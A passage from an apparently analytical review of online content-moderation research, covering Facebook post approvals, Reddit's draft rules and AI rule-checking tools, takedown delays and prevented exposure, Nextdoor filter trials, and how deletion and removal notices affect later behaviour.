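The communities weren't randomly assigned a number of rules, so something else about them might explain these patterns. All 33 had volunteered or accepted an invitation, and Reddit employees helped some of them improve their rules. Communities that adopted the feature without this help might write worse rules and see smaller benefits.

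### Holding every post for approval

People can often recognise an off-topic post or a veiled insult that a text pattern can't. Facebook lets group administrators hold every post until a group leader approves it. In *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 233,402 groups between March and July 2021, of which 8,767 switched this setting on.

The groups that changed their settings were not chosen at random. They had typically been growing quickly, and deletions often spiked on the day of the change. To account for this, the researchers paired each one with a group that hadn't changed its settings but had similar membership, activity and moderation over the previous four weeks. They dropped the 16% of groups for which they found no good match.

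In groups that turned approvals on, the average number of published posts fell from about 80 a day to about 30. The matched groups had no such fall. Leaders approved about 63% of submissions in the average group, but people also submitted less over time, from 76 posts a day at the start to 58 after four weeks. By then, roughly 22 of the 50 posts lost each day were no longer being submitted, and leaders hadn't approved the other 28.

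Among the posts that did appear, comments per post rose from 7.6 to 13.4, and the share that members reported fell from 0.75% to 0.10%, compared with a fall from 0.78% to 0.60% in the matched groups. The drop in reports is good evidence that leaders were catching posts that members would have objected to. The rise in comments per post is harder to interpret, because members had fewer posts to choose from and may simply have concentrated their comments on the ones that were left. The total number of comments fell from 402 a day to 233.

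Approving posts raised the share of leaders' time in the group spent in moderation tools from about 25% to 45%, but didn't significantly increase the average time each leader spent in the group. Groups also tended to appoint more leaders, and in the largest groups each leader spent more time. Authors had to wait for approval, which took more than 2.7 hours on average in half of the groups and nearly six hours or more in a quarter. The number of posts fell more sharply in groups where approval was slower.

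This is weaker evidence than the Reddit trial. Leaders who turned on approvals might have become stricter in other ways at the same time, and matching on past activity can't rule that out. The study also followed groups for only four weeks after the change.

Even so, published posts fell by more than 60% on Facebook and rose by about 5% on Reddit. Some of this difference must be due to the groups themselves, since many turned to approvals when under strain. But the two methods also treat authors differently. With a draft rule, authors see immediately what to correct, and an acceptable post goes through at once. With a hold, everyone has to wait, including those who followed the rules, and authors get no advice before submitting.

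A hold can be much shorter if software does the checking. Reddit's safety systems check video comments before anyone can see them, according to Releasebot. In September 2026, Reddit also announced a delay of a few seconds for reply notifications in communities that use content filters. If a filter removes an abusive reply within that time, the person it was aimed at doesn't get a notification.

### How Reddit has extended draft rules

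Reddit has added several kinds of condition since the trial. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Post Guidance could now check links and the titles of image posts, with checks on the images themselves still planned. Reddit's May changelog added rules that depend on a post's flair, a label showing its type. Moderators can also write draft rules for comments, and the May update lets them treat replies differently from comments made directly on a post. That could make draft rules more relevant to abuse, since arguments tend to happen in replies, but the trial tested them only on posts.

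One experiment from October 2026 targets posting behavior rather than the text of a post. Anyone who submits very similar content to too many communities sees a message to try again in 12 hours.

Reddit has also tried using AI to check drafts. While the company was still developing post guidance, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the feature would flag material before publication. 9to5Mac, which called the prototype AI-powered, quotes him as saying, "The new user gets feedback, and the mod doesn't have to deal with it." The version in the trial matched text patterns instead. It gave users feedback, but human moderators removed as much as before.

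9to5Mac's *Your Reddit posts will now be less likely to break the rules* describes a test in Reddit's mobile apps where users could ask an AI to check a post before submitting it. They could run a first check after typing only the title. PhoneArena describes a check that runs automatically during writing and shows the author which rule the post might break.

Reddit's newer tool, Rules Hub, checks content after it is submitted. Moderators write a rule in plain language, and a language model checks whether a post or comment matches what the rule is meant to cover. If it does, the tool can send it to moderators, filter it or remove it, according to a Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that more than 700 communities had tested it by August. Reddit eventually wants Rules Hub, draft rules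 and its safety filters to take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. But the company says Rules Hub isn't yet ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, Android Authority reports.

If that plan goes ahead, simple requirements could still be enforced in the draft, while a model handles matters of judgement after submission. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using such models in the draft too, where they could enforce rules like "be kind" that no text pattern can express. They warn that moderators might then lose the precise control that patterns give them.

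Authors might also find a model's warnings harder to act on than an instruction like "Add a question mark", because a warning that a post seems unkind may not make clear what to change. Unless the model also suggested a better wording, more people might give up instead of fixing their posts, including some whose posts were acceptable.

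## How much exposure does removal after publication prevent?

A platform can still remove a post that gets past any checks on the draft, but by then people have had time to see it. On Facebook in the summer of 2023, removal prevented only about a quarter of the likes, comments and shares that deleted posts would otherwise have received. Posts there gained half their engagement within a few hours, while removal typically seems to have taken most of a day. Illegal content on several large platforms has stayed up for weeks or months.

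### Estimating what would have happened

The number of posts a platform removes doesn't show how much exposure it prevented, because deleting a post that everyone has already read counts the same as deleting one after a minute. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, therefore proposed a measure called *prevented dissemination*. It uses engagement, meaning the reactions, comments and shares a post receives, and compares the amount a post had when it disappeared with the total it would have reached:

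prevented dissemination = (predicted total − engagement before removal) / predicted total.

Researchers can't observe how much engagement a removed post would have gained, so they have to predict it from posts that stayed up. Some of the same researchers did this in an earlier study, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023). For each Facebook page, they calculated how much engagement surviving posts gained, on average, at each age. If a removed post was last online at 21 hours, they treated the engagement that the page's average post gained after that age as the amount prevented. They used a separate engagement curve for viral posts, defined as those with at least 14,600 engagements, because these keep attracting attention for longer.

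To test the method, they pretended to delete 10,000 posts that were still online and compared the predictions with what happened. Accuracy for individual posts was about 90%, or 84% for viral ones. Many of the errors cancelled out, so the predicted totals were within 3.2% of the truth for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones. The method is therefore more reliable for thousands of removals together than for any one of them. It may also underestimate how much exposure the fastest removals prevent, since a post deleted before it went viral would presumably count as an ordinary one.

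### Facebook's removals in 2023

Edelson and colleagues followed 2.6 million public posts in American English, Ukrainian and Russian from 17,504 news and entertainment pages between 17 June and 1 August 2023. The median post took three hours to reach half its engagement, and 83.5% of engagement arrived within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*.

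Suppose a post follows this pattern and would eventually draw 1,000 engagements. If Facebook removes it after three hours, 500 have already happened and the removal prevents the other 500, so the prevented dissemination is 50%. If Facebook removes it after 48 hours, 835 have happened and the removal prevents 165, or 16.5%. The post draws 335 engagements in those extra 45 hours, fewer than in its first three hours.

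Removals in the sample prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. The paper's abstract doesn't give a typical removal time, but we can roughly estimate one from the two points on the curve. If engagement rises by an equal amount each time a post's age doubles, it grows by about 8 percentage points per doubling between three and 48 hours. A post would then have 24–30% of its engagement still to come when it is 16 to 26 hours old.

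The researchers counted few removals, with 12,864 in English (0.7% of posts), 1,071 in Ukrainian (0.2%) and 2,223 in Russian (0.5%). Edelson blames a mismatch in speed, telling the university that "Facebook has a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation". On this view, a platform could prevent more exposure by removing posts sooner or by showing new posts to people more slowly.

### The 2021 Capitol riot

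The earlier study covered the weeks around 6 January 2021, when a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Goldstein and colleagues used daily records of posts by 2,551 American news publishers, which they originally collected for a study of misinformation.

In the three weeks before the riot period, 3,843 posts disappeared from pages that otherwise stayed up. Half were last seen within 21 hours of publication. Posts received 90% of their engagement in the first 30 hours, and the removals prevented only 21.2% of the removed posts' engagement. The 2023 figure is slightly higher, but the samples and prediction methods differ too much to show that Facebook improved.

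On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", a slogan of people who claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Deletions of older posts rose sharply the next day. Of the 2,300 posts individually removed in this last period, 1,075 had been up for more than 30 hours. Removing those 1,075 prevented 0.60% of their predicted engagement, because almost everyone who was going to react to them had already done so. Facebook may have had other reasons to delete them, such as making its new policy clear.

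The study also shows that an hour's delay in removal allows far more engagement with some posts than with others. Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed before the riot period were viral, but removing each one prevented an average of 7,289 engagements, compared with 151 for an ordinary post. Those 61 removals, 1.6% of the total, therefore account for about 44% of all the engagement prevented. Yet Facebook took a median of 24 hours to remove viral posts, compared with 21 for ordinary ones. In the hour before the median removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements and an ordinary one gained 7.5.

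### What the Facebook samples missed

Edelson told Northeastern that most of the posts removed in 2023 were "a variety of spam". The 24–30% figure therefore mainly reflects how quickly Facebook dealt with clickbait and fraud on news and entertainment pages, and threats or hate speech may have come down faster or slower. The researchers also couldn't tell why any particular post had disappeared. In the Capitol riot data, for example, an American charity for missing children had deleted 185 of its own posts, as it routinely does when children are found. Its deletions were much slower than most, which is one reason Goldstein and colleagues think Facebook removed most of the other deleted posts.

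Engagement is also only a stand-in for views, which Facebook's research tool didn't provide. If views build up at the same pace as reactions, the percentages still hold, but far more people read a post than react to it, so the engagement counts greatly understate how many people were exposed.

The percentages are less useful for a personal insult, because the most important reader is its target, who may get a notification within seconds. Removing the insult after a minute might prevent 99% of its engagement, but the target may already have read it.

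Both studies also leave out anything Facebook blocked at upload. Goldstein and colleagues cite Facebook's claim that it deletes up to 90% of violations before anyone is likely to have seen them. If that is true, and later removals prevent about a quarter of the engagement on the other 10%, the whole system prevents more than 92% of engagement with violating posts, assuming each would have reached the same size audience. Nearly all of that benefit would come from blocking posts before publication or deleting them almost immediately. But the claim is Facebook's own, and it presumably covers only violations that the company eventually found.

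Prevented dissemination likewise leaves out violations that the platform never finds. A platform that removed a single post within seconds and left every other violation up would score nearly 100%. The measure can show whether removals came in time, but not how much harmful content stayed up.

The daily records in the Capitol riot study create two smaller errors in opposite directions. They could miss posts that Facebook deleted within hours, which makes removal look less effective than it was. A post could also have stayed up for up to a day after it last appeared in them, which makes removal look more effective. Both errors should be smaller in the 2023 study, which checked English posts every six hours and other posts every two.

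### Simulating faster and slower removal

Researchers can simulate how far illegal content would spread if it were left online, since they can't leave it up to find out. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) first estimated how long such content stays up, using the European Union's public database of moderation decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit a "statement of reasons" to the database for each decision. The researchers took the 2024 records in which five platforms gave illegality as the ground for acting, and measured the time from posting to removal.

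They then fitted a *survival curve*, which gives the share of illegal posts still online after *t* days:

P(t) = e^(−t/τ).

Here τ is the average delay before removal. The same curve can also be written as P(t) = 2^(−t/h), where *h* is the half-life, the time by which half of the posts are gone. The half-life is always about 0.69 times τ. It is shorter than the average delay because a few posts that stay up for a long time raise the average.

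| Platform | Records | Average delay τ (days) | Half-life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 | 4 |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 | 21 |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 | 60 |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 | 94 |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 | 198 |

Truong and colleagues estimated the effect of such delays with an agent-based model, in which simulated users follow simple rules. The model's 10,006 users were linked by a follower network taken from Twitter. At each step, a user could write a post, reshare one from their feed or do nothing, and users preferred to reshare posts that were appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new posts were illegal. Each illegal post had the same chance of being removed at every step, and removed posts vanished from all feeds. The researchers set this chance so that the average delay matched the chosen τ.

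The researchers ran the model with average delays ranging from two hours to 739 days and compared each result with a version that had no removal:

- When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut illegal content by about 95–100%. This held for its share of users' feeds, the number of times people saw it and the number of people who saw any.
- At an average of one day, removal cut the number of views and the number of people reached by only about 60%.
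- Beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect.

By these estimates, every platform in the table removed content too slowly to achieve even the 60% reduction, and Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube removed it too late to make any significant difference.

The simulation may still be too optimistic about a one-day delay. In the three weeks before the Capitol riot period, posts deleted from Facebook were last seen at an average age of about 24 hours, and their removal prevented only 21% of engagement. Part of the difference arises because, under the survival curve, many posts come down well before the average removal time, whereas the Facebook records tended to miss such early deletions. But combining the model's removal pattern with the pace of engagement measured on Facebook in 2023 still gives a reduction of only about a third (again interpolating between the two published points), so posts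 seem to spread more slowly in the simulation than on Facebook. One likely reason is that simulated users see only what the people they follow have shared, whereas real platforms also recommend posts from strangers.

How much exposure a day's delay allows also depends on the platform. *Government regulation may curb social media harmful content* (University of Technology Sydney, 2023) describes a modelling study by Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. In their figures, content gets half of its engagement within 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. The article reports their finding that outside moderation required by governments could probably limit harm even with a 24-hour turnaround, a more hopeful conclusion than Truong and colleagues reached. That is easy to believe for YouTube, where most of a video's audience is still to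 come after a day, but harder to believe for an ordinary post on Twitter, unless stopping the few posts that keep spreading for days prevents most of the harm.

### How reliable are the half-lives?

The half-lives above depend heavily on the curve that Truong and colleagues chose. It fits short delays reasonably well but underestimates how many posts stayed up for a very long time, so the researchers call their estimates optimistic.

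Their breakdown by type of content shows roughly how large the problem is. If τ were the true average, the average across types, weighted by the number of records, should equal the platform's overall figure. Instead, the weighted average is about 361 days for YouTube, compared with an overall figure of 286, and about 10 days for TikTok, compared with 6. The corresponding half-lives would be 250 days instead of 198 for YouTube and nearly 7 instead of 4 for TikTok. The difference hardly matters for YouTube, since removal at either speed is far too slow to prevent much exposure in the simulation. It matters more for TikTok, because the effect of removal is still falling steeply between six and ten days.

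To find a half-life, researchers can look up the day by which half of the posts had been removed, instead of fitting a curve. That figure would at least not depend on assumptions about the slowest removals.

The ranking of platforms is also misleading, because they removed different things. Copyright violations made up 92% of YouTube's records, with an average delay of 276 days. The average delay for hate speech was similar on YouTube (12 days) and TikTok (10 days), but for child endangerment it was 88 days on YouTube and one day on TikTok. YouTube's privacy cases had an average delay of 2,362 days, more than six years, perhaps because people often object to old videos. Removing such a video may prevent few views but still matter a great deal to the person in it.

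The records also cover only a small and possibly unusual share of moderation. Platforms don't have to decide whether content is illegal if it breaks their own rules, and they cite those rules for more than 99% of decisions. The researchers left out X (formerly Twitter) because its data looked suspicious.

Newer data from the database doesn't establish how long illegal content stays up. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, after the EU standardised its reporting rules. It finds problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at every platform. The delay it measures runs from the moderation decision to the platform's report of it. LinkedIn's delay was practically zero, which shows that it reported promptly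 but not how long the content had been online.

In August 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reported 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms over the previous six months, with 42% of the decisions classed as fully automated. Automation may shorten delays: Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million earlier statements and found that automated decisions tended to come faster than manual ones. But platforms probably automate the easiest cases, which people might also have decided quickly. Software can also be slow if it waits for a complaint, as one of Nextdoor's two filters did.

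### Deadlines that start with a report

Some governments have tried to speed up removal by law. Germany and Austria gave platforms 24 hours to take down obviously illegal content and a week for less clear cases. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in 2020, partly because platforms would have had to judge what was illegal without time to wait for a court. The Digital Services Act has since replaced fixed deadlines with a duty to act "expeditiously".

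These deadlines started when someone notified the platform, so they didn't shorten the time before that. Truong and colleagues cite reports from 2024 in which the median time from notification to action was under 24 hours at most platforms. In Germany and Austria in 2022, platforms removed 80% of illegal content within a day. If platforms act within a day of notification but illegal posts stay up for weeks on average, most of the delay must come before anyone reports them. The comparison is rough because the 2024 reports don't separate illegal content from other violations, but the gap is very large.

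Suppose an illegal post stays on Facebook for 31 days, the fitted average, and nobody reports it for the first 30. A law that cut the platform's response time from a day to an hour would reduce the post's time online by about 3%. In the simulation, such a small reduction in a long delay would make almost no difference to how many people saw the post.

A 24-hour deadline would also allow a lot of exposure, even if someone reported every post immediately. At the pace measured on Facebook in 2023, a post receives about three quarters of its engagement in the first day. A platform that used the full 24 hours would therefore prevent only about a quarter of the engagement, roughly what Facebook already achieved.

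Reporting a post doesn't guarantee its removal either. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported illegal content to very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, and they removed only about half of it. The platforms may have disagreed with HateAid about what was illegal. A stricter time limit wouldn't by itself have changed those decisions, and it could push platforms to delete lawful posts to avoid fines.

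Truong and colleagues suggest removing only obvious cases immediately and showing doubtful posts to fewer people until someone has reviewed them. Goldstein and colleagues propose recommending new posts more slowly, or having people check posts that seem likely to go viral before they gain much engagement. Such checks could cover a lot of exposure with few reviews. In the 2023 sample, the most popular 1% of English posts received 58% of the engagement on all English posts. Across all three languages, 1% of posts is fewer than 600 a day. But it is hard to predict within the first hour or so which posts these will be, and every wrong guess would either delay an acceptable post or let a harmful one spread.

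## Does hiding or removing a post change what people do next?

Even after most readers have seen a post, acting on it might still influence what people write next. On Facebook, deleting a comment and warning its author roughly halved the author's rule-breaking over the next week, while hiding a comment without telling the author had no measurable effect. Two large trials on Nextdoor also found that hiding offensive content didn't change behaviour, but the filters hid so little per person that the trials are weaker evidence than their size suggests. These results fit the idea that people behave better when they know the platform has acted, but none of the studies isolates the effect of knowing.

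### The Nextdoor trials

Each of the two trials by Grüning and Katsaros compared 50,000 members who had a filter with 50,000 without one. The first filter, in 2022, hid a comment only if someone had reported it and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had read these comments before anyone reported them, so members with the filter saw only 12% fewer offensive comments. The second filter, which started in November 2023, didn't require reports and cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

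Neither filter significantly changed how often members visited Nextdoor, how much they read or posted, or how many offensive posts and comments they wrote. Of the 24 outcomes other than views of offensive content, the filters detectably affected only one. In the second trial, the average toxicity of the comments people saw fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it, as one would expect from hiding toxic comments.

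The researchers designed the second trial to test whether the 12% cut in the first was too small to influence anyone. A 95% cut made no difference either, so they attribute the lack of effect to hiding content silently rather than to hiding too little of it.

### How much did the filters hide?

The percentages are a misleading measure of the two filters' strength, because members of the second trial saw very little offensive content to begin with. The table shows averages per member after the trials started.

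| | Without filter | With filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: offensive comments seen in 30 days | 2.354 | 2.070 | 0.284 (12%) |
| Second trial: offensive posts seen in 60 days | 0.085 | 0.004 | 0.081 (95%) |
| Second trial: offensive comments seen in 60 days | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.166 (70%) |

The second filter therefore spared the average member about 0.25 offensive items in two months, compared with 0.28 in one month for the first. By this measure, the second filter had the weaker effect, but the comparison is rough because the first trial counted comments that members had reported and the second counted text that a classifier had scored as toxic.

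The second trial's averages make sense only as totals for 60 days, although the paper describes the measures as daily and an appendix gives one of them per person per day. They include an average of 12 visits to the platform, which is implausible for a single day because 69% of a subsample of 40,000 members hadn't visited at all in the month before the trial. Even if the figures were daily, the average member without the filter would have seen only about five offensive posts in two months.

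In the same subsample, 93% of members had seen no offensive posts or comments in the month before the trial, so the filter probably had no such content to hide for most people. The researchers found no change in posting among the 2,828 members who had seen some, but that group was too small for them to detect anything but a large effect.

The full trials were also too small to rule out a modest change in offensive posting. According to the paper, they could reliably detect an effect of 2% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much members differ from one another). For visits in the second trial, that is about 0.9 per member, or 7% of the average, so the trial is reasonably good evidence that the filter didn't drive people away. But offensive comments are so rare, and so unevenly spread among members, that an effect of that size is about half the average number written. The trials would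 probably have missed a reduction as small as the 6.4% achieved by Twitter's reconsideration notices.

The paper supports its null results with *Bayes factors*, which here measure how well the data fit the hypothesis that the filter had an effect, relative to the hypothesis that it had none. A factor of 0.1 means that the data favour "no effect" by ten to one. Most of the factors for members' behaviour are around 0.1, but the researchers calculated them from random subsamples of 1,000 people because the full dataset would have taken too much computation.

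Views of offensive content can be used to check this method, because the second filter certainly reduced them. Views of offensive comments fell by 70%, a clear drop in the full sample, yet the Bayes factor is 0.099, which favours "no effect" by about ten to one. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and the Bayes factor is 1.5, which barely favours an effect. Since the test missed a 70% fall in views, it can't rule out a much smaller change in what people write.

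In the trials, members were chosen at random to have offensive content hidden from them. An offensive post disappeared for members with the filter and stayed visible to those without it, whichever group its author was in. The trials therefore test whether people behave differently when they see less offensive content, but they can't show whether authors change their behaviour when a platform hides their posts, with or without telling them.

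### A filter that hid more

A smaller experiment suggests that silently hiding content can change behaviour if enough is hidden. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them.

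The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared in these people's browsers. On Nextdoor, the second filter hid only about 0.1% of posts and comments, based on the roughly 250 that members without it saw in 60 days. The difference is partly because the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3 for toxicity, while Nextdoor's threshold was 0.70.

People with the extension's filter wrote posts and comments that were, on average, 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. This may be because they had fewer insults to answer. They also spent 9% less time on Facebook and more time on sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit.

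The participants were heavy desktop users, mostly recruited through Twitter advertisements, and may have encountered more hostility than the average Nextdoor member. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that silent filtering does not change behaviour. It also means that visitor numbers may not stay stable, as Nextdoor's did, on a platform that hides a larger share of its content.

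### Just above and just below Facebook's thresholds

The study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looks more directly at the people who wrote the comments. It covers 412 million English-language comments that adults in the United States posted between June and August 2022. Facebook scored how likely each comment was to break its rules on violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, so that people saw them only if they chose to view all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and sent the people who wrote them a warning.

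The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing comments just above each threshold with similar ones just below it. As a check, they made the same comparison of the commenters' behaviour before they posted the comments and found no significant differences.

Crossing the threshold didn't guarantee deletion, because other systems could exempt a comment, and user reports could bring down one that scored lower. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion:

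effect of deletion = (change in later violations at the threshold) / (change in the probability of deletion at the threshold).

Suppose the chance of deletion rises from 20% to 80% at the threshold, and authors just above it later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than those just below it. Crossing the threshold leads to deletion for only an additional 60% of comments, so the estimated effect of each deletion is 0.06 / 0.6, or 0.10 fewer violations.

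The next table shows the real estimates for people without a recent violation, with plausible ranges in brackets. In the table, a violation means a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Change per author | After deletion | After hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | +0.007 (−0.011 to +0.026) |
| Violations, 28 days | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | +0.032 (−0.007 to +0.071) |
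| Posts and comments, 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.6 (−1.4 to +0.3) |
| Posts and comments, 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) | −0.4 (−6.1 to +5.4) |

Authors just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first week, so deletion cut violations by about half and activity by about a third. The null result for hiding is much more informative than Nextdoor's because hiding a comment could have prevented at most 0.011 violations per author in the first week, less than a tenth of the estimate for deletion.

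The researchers describe the effect on rule-breaking as long-lasting and the effect on activity as temporary. But the 28-day figures are running totals that include the first week, and about 60% of the four-week reduction in violations came in those seven days, so the effect on rule-breaking seems to have weakened without reversing. The 28-day estimate for activity is too imprecise to show whether people went back to commenting as much as before.

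Another weakness is that the outcome measure would count someone as having improved if they learned to word a threat so that Facebook's systems missed it.

### What happened in the rest of the thread

Deleting a comment also affected the rest of the thread. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deletion reduced later violations by about 0.95, from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. It also prevented about 13 of the 28 further comments such a thread would otherwise have attracted, so part of the drop in violations came from people commenting less. Together, the two figures suggest that violations fell from about 5.4% of later comments to about 3.8%.

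Most of this change came from other people. When the researchers excluded later comments by the person whose comment was deleted, deletion still prevented 0.88 violations. These other people received no warning, and Facebook left no sign that a comment had been there. They may have behaved better because they had nothing to retaliate against, or because the warned author had stopped arguing with them.

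The researchers found no significant effect in longer threads, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. A single deletion may also matter less when people have many other comments to react to.

### Using the moderators' delay

Facebook's software acts within moments, but volunteer moderators often take hours. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) used that delay to separate the effect of removing a comment from the effect of having written it. The study looked at r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community where moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. About 40% of removals took more than two hours.

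Suppose Ana posts a rude comment at noon and moderators remove it at 3 p.m. She writes one comment at 2 p.m., before the removal, and another at 4 p.m. If the second is more polite, the removal may be the reason, but she may also have calmed down. The researchers therefore paired people like Ana with people like Ben, who also posted a rule-breaking comment at noon but had it removed at 3.30. Ben's comments at 2 p.m. and 3.15 show how people change over the same hours without a removal. If Ana improves more than Ben, the researchers attribute the difference to the removal.

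The researchers found 1,139 matched pairs for comments in the same discussion and 775 for comments elsewhere in the community. In both cases, people were less likely to break the rules again in their first comment after a removal, and the matched group showed no similar drop. They found no evidence that removal reduced swearing or helped people write more persuasive comments.

A simpler before-and-after comparison made removal look much more beneficial. After 2,752 removals, people swore less, changed more minds, received higher scores and commented more often. But the comparison with matched users did not show that removal caused the improvements in language and quality. People may instead have calmed down after an unusually bad moment.

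Srinivasan and colleagues call their study exploratory. It covers only the next comment, and only people active enough to comment both before and after the removal. People whose comments were removed also left the community at somewhat higher rates than other members, so those who stayed may have been the ones most willing to follow the rules.

### Do explanations help?

ChangeMyView's moderators usually reply to a removed comment with the reason and instructions for appealing. Many other Reddit communities remove posts without explanation. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) compared the two practices using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. People who received an explanation had lower odds of further removals. Jhaver and colleagues found no significant advantage for explanations written by people over those posted by bots, so a platform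 could use bots to explain removals cheaply.

Explanations may not fully account for the drop in repeat offences, since moderators choose when to give them. They might explain more often to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, who would be less likely to offend again anyway. Communities that explain their decisions may also have clearer rules, which could itself reduce repeat offences.

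A newer University of Florida study, *Balancing Acts* (Shan and Qiu, 2026), also found that people whose posts moderators had removed went on to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes. The study covered about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts in 40 communities. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports that the effects were stronger when people received an explanation or guidelines, and that users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

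Shan and Qiu used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much two groups change over time. This accounts for lasting differences between people, such as some being ruder than others. It doesn't account for a temporary lapse in behavior unless people in the comparison group have just had one too.

The account that sends an explanation may matter as well. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million Reddit removals with explanations between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely each person was to cut back sharply on posting, to keep breaking rules, or to do neither, which they counted as compliance. Compliance was highest after messages from bots. Sharp drops in posting were most likely after messages from a shared "modteam" account, which doesn't identify an individual moderator.

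This mostly reflects who kept posting, because repeat violations were rare and hardly differed between the three kinds of sender. Bots may also handle more of the simple formatting mistakes, which are easy to correct and less upsetting to hear about. Everyone in the study received an explanation, so it can't show how much better explaining a removal is than giving no explanation.

### Is the notice what matters?

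Grüning and Katsaros suggest that deletion worked on Facebook and hiding didn't because only deletion came with a warning message to the author. The best evidence for this comes from Facebook's deletion threshold. Comments just below the threshold were normally hidden already, so most readers couldn't see comments on either side of it, and Facebook acted immediately in both cases. Since neither timing nor visibility to most readers can explain much of the difference, the warning is the most obvious remaining explanation.

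But the warning could also say that Facebook might restrict people's accounts if they did it again, and those with a recent violation lost the ability to post for a day. The same message without a threat might have had less effect. On ChangeMyView, a third removal within six months triggered a temporary suspension. In both places, people may have been responding more to the prospect of punishment than to learning what they had done wrong.

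The evidence that hiding failed on Facebook is also limited, because it comes from the lower threshold, where comments were milder and their authors may have had less to improve. Hiding serious threats without telling their authors might have had some effect, but Facebook deleted most such threats.

Other evidence suggests that notifying people about their posts isn't necessary to change what they write, and isn't always enough. The browser extension changed what people wrote without any such notice. Economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán reported a random selection of hateful tweets, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. In his summary of the results, ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), he found no evidence that reporting changed how active or toxic the people who posted them were. However, users whom the tweets had attacked spent 13 more minutes a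 week on Twitter, an increase of 13%. Reporting a tweet didn't guarantee its removal, so the experiment may have understated any effect of removal on the people who posted the tweets. Still, the results suggest that removal can help the people attacked even if it doesn't change the attackers' behavior.

Notifying authors probably changes their later behaviour, at least when the notice carries some threat of consequences. The evidence that notification matters more than timing is much weaker, because none of these studies gave people the same notice at different times. Twitter's reconsideration notices reached authors before they posted and seem to have reduced later offensive replies a little, but Twitter never tested the same message after posting.

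### An experiment that could separate notice from timing

A platform could separate the effect of hiding a post sooner from the effect of notifying its author by varying both. It would enrol people when they first post something its classifier flags, as Twitter did, and randomly assign them to four equal groups. It would hide flagged posts immediately for two groups and after 24 hours for the other two. In each pair, it would notify the authors in one group and tell those in the other nothing. The notice would always use the same words and wouldn't threaten any penalty.

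If notice matters more, people who receive it should write fewer offensive posts afterwards, whether the platform acted at once or a day later. If timing matters more, immediate hiding should work better even when people aren't notified. Notice may also work only when it is prompt, while people still remember why they were angry. A fifth group could see the same words before posting, to test whether the chance to edit adds anything.

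Raters who don't know which group an author belongs to should judge the later posts, so that disguised insults don't count as improvement. The platform would also have to hide posts from all readers, unlike in the Nextdoor trials. With about 55,000 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would be the same size as Twitter's trial. If offensive posting varied as much between people as it did in that trial, the experiment could estimate the average effects of notice and of timing about as precisely as Twitter estimated the effect of its notices. Testing whether prompt notice works especially well would take more participants.

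Leaving harmful posts up for a day would be hard to justify, so the experiment would have to use borderline content that the platform could otherwise leave up. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to tell authors when they remove or demote content, so a company might have to go outside the EU to test the groups that aren't told.

Reddit may be able to answer part of the question sooner by sending the automatic removal messages it began testing in October 2026 to a random half of the authors whose posts are removed. Comparing what the two halves do next would show how much the message adds to the effect of the removal, but not whether a message before posting would work better.

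## How can a model's answer be judged before it is finished?

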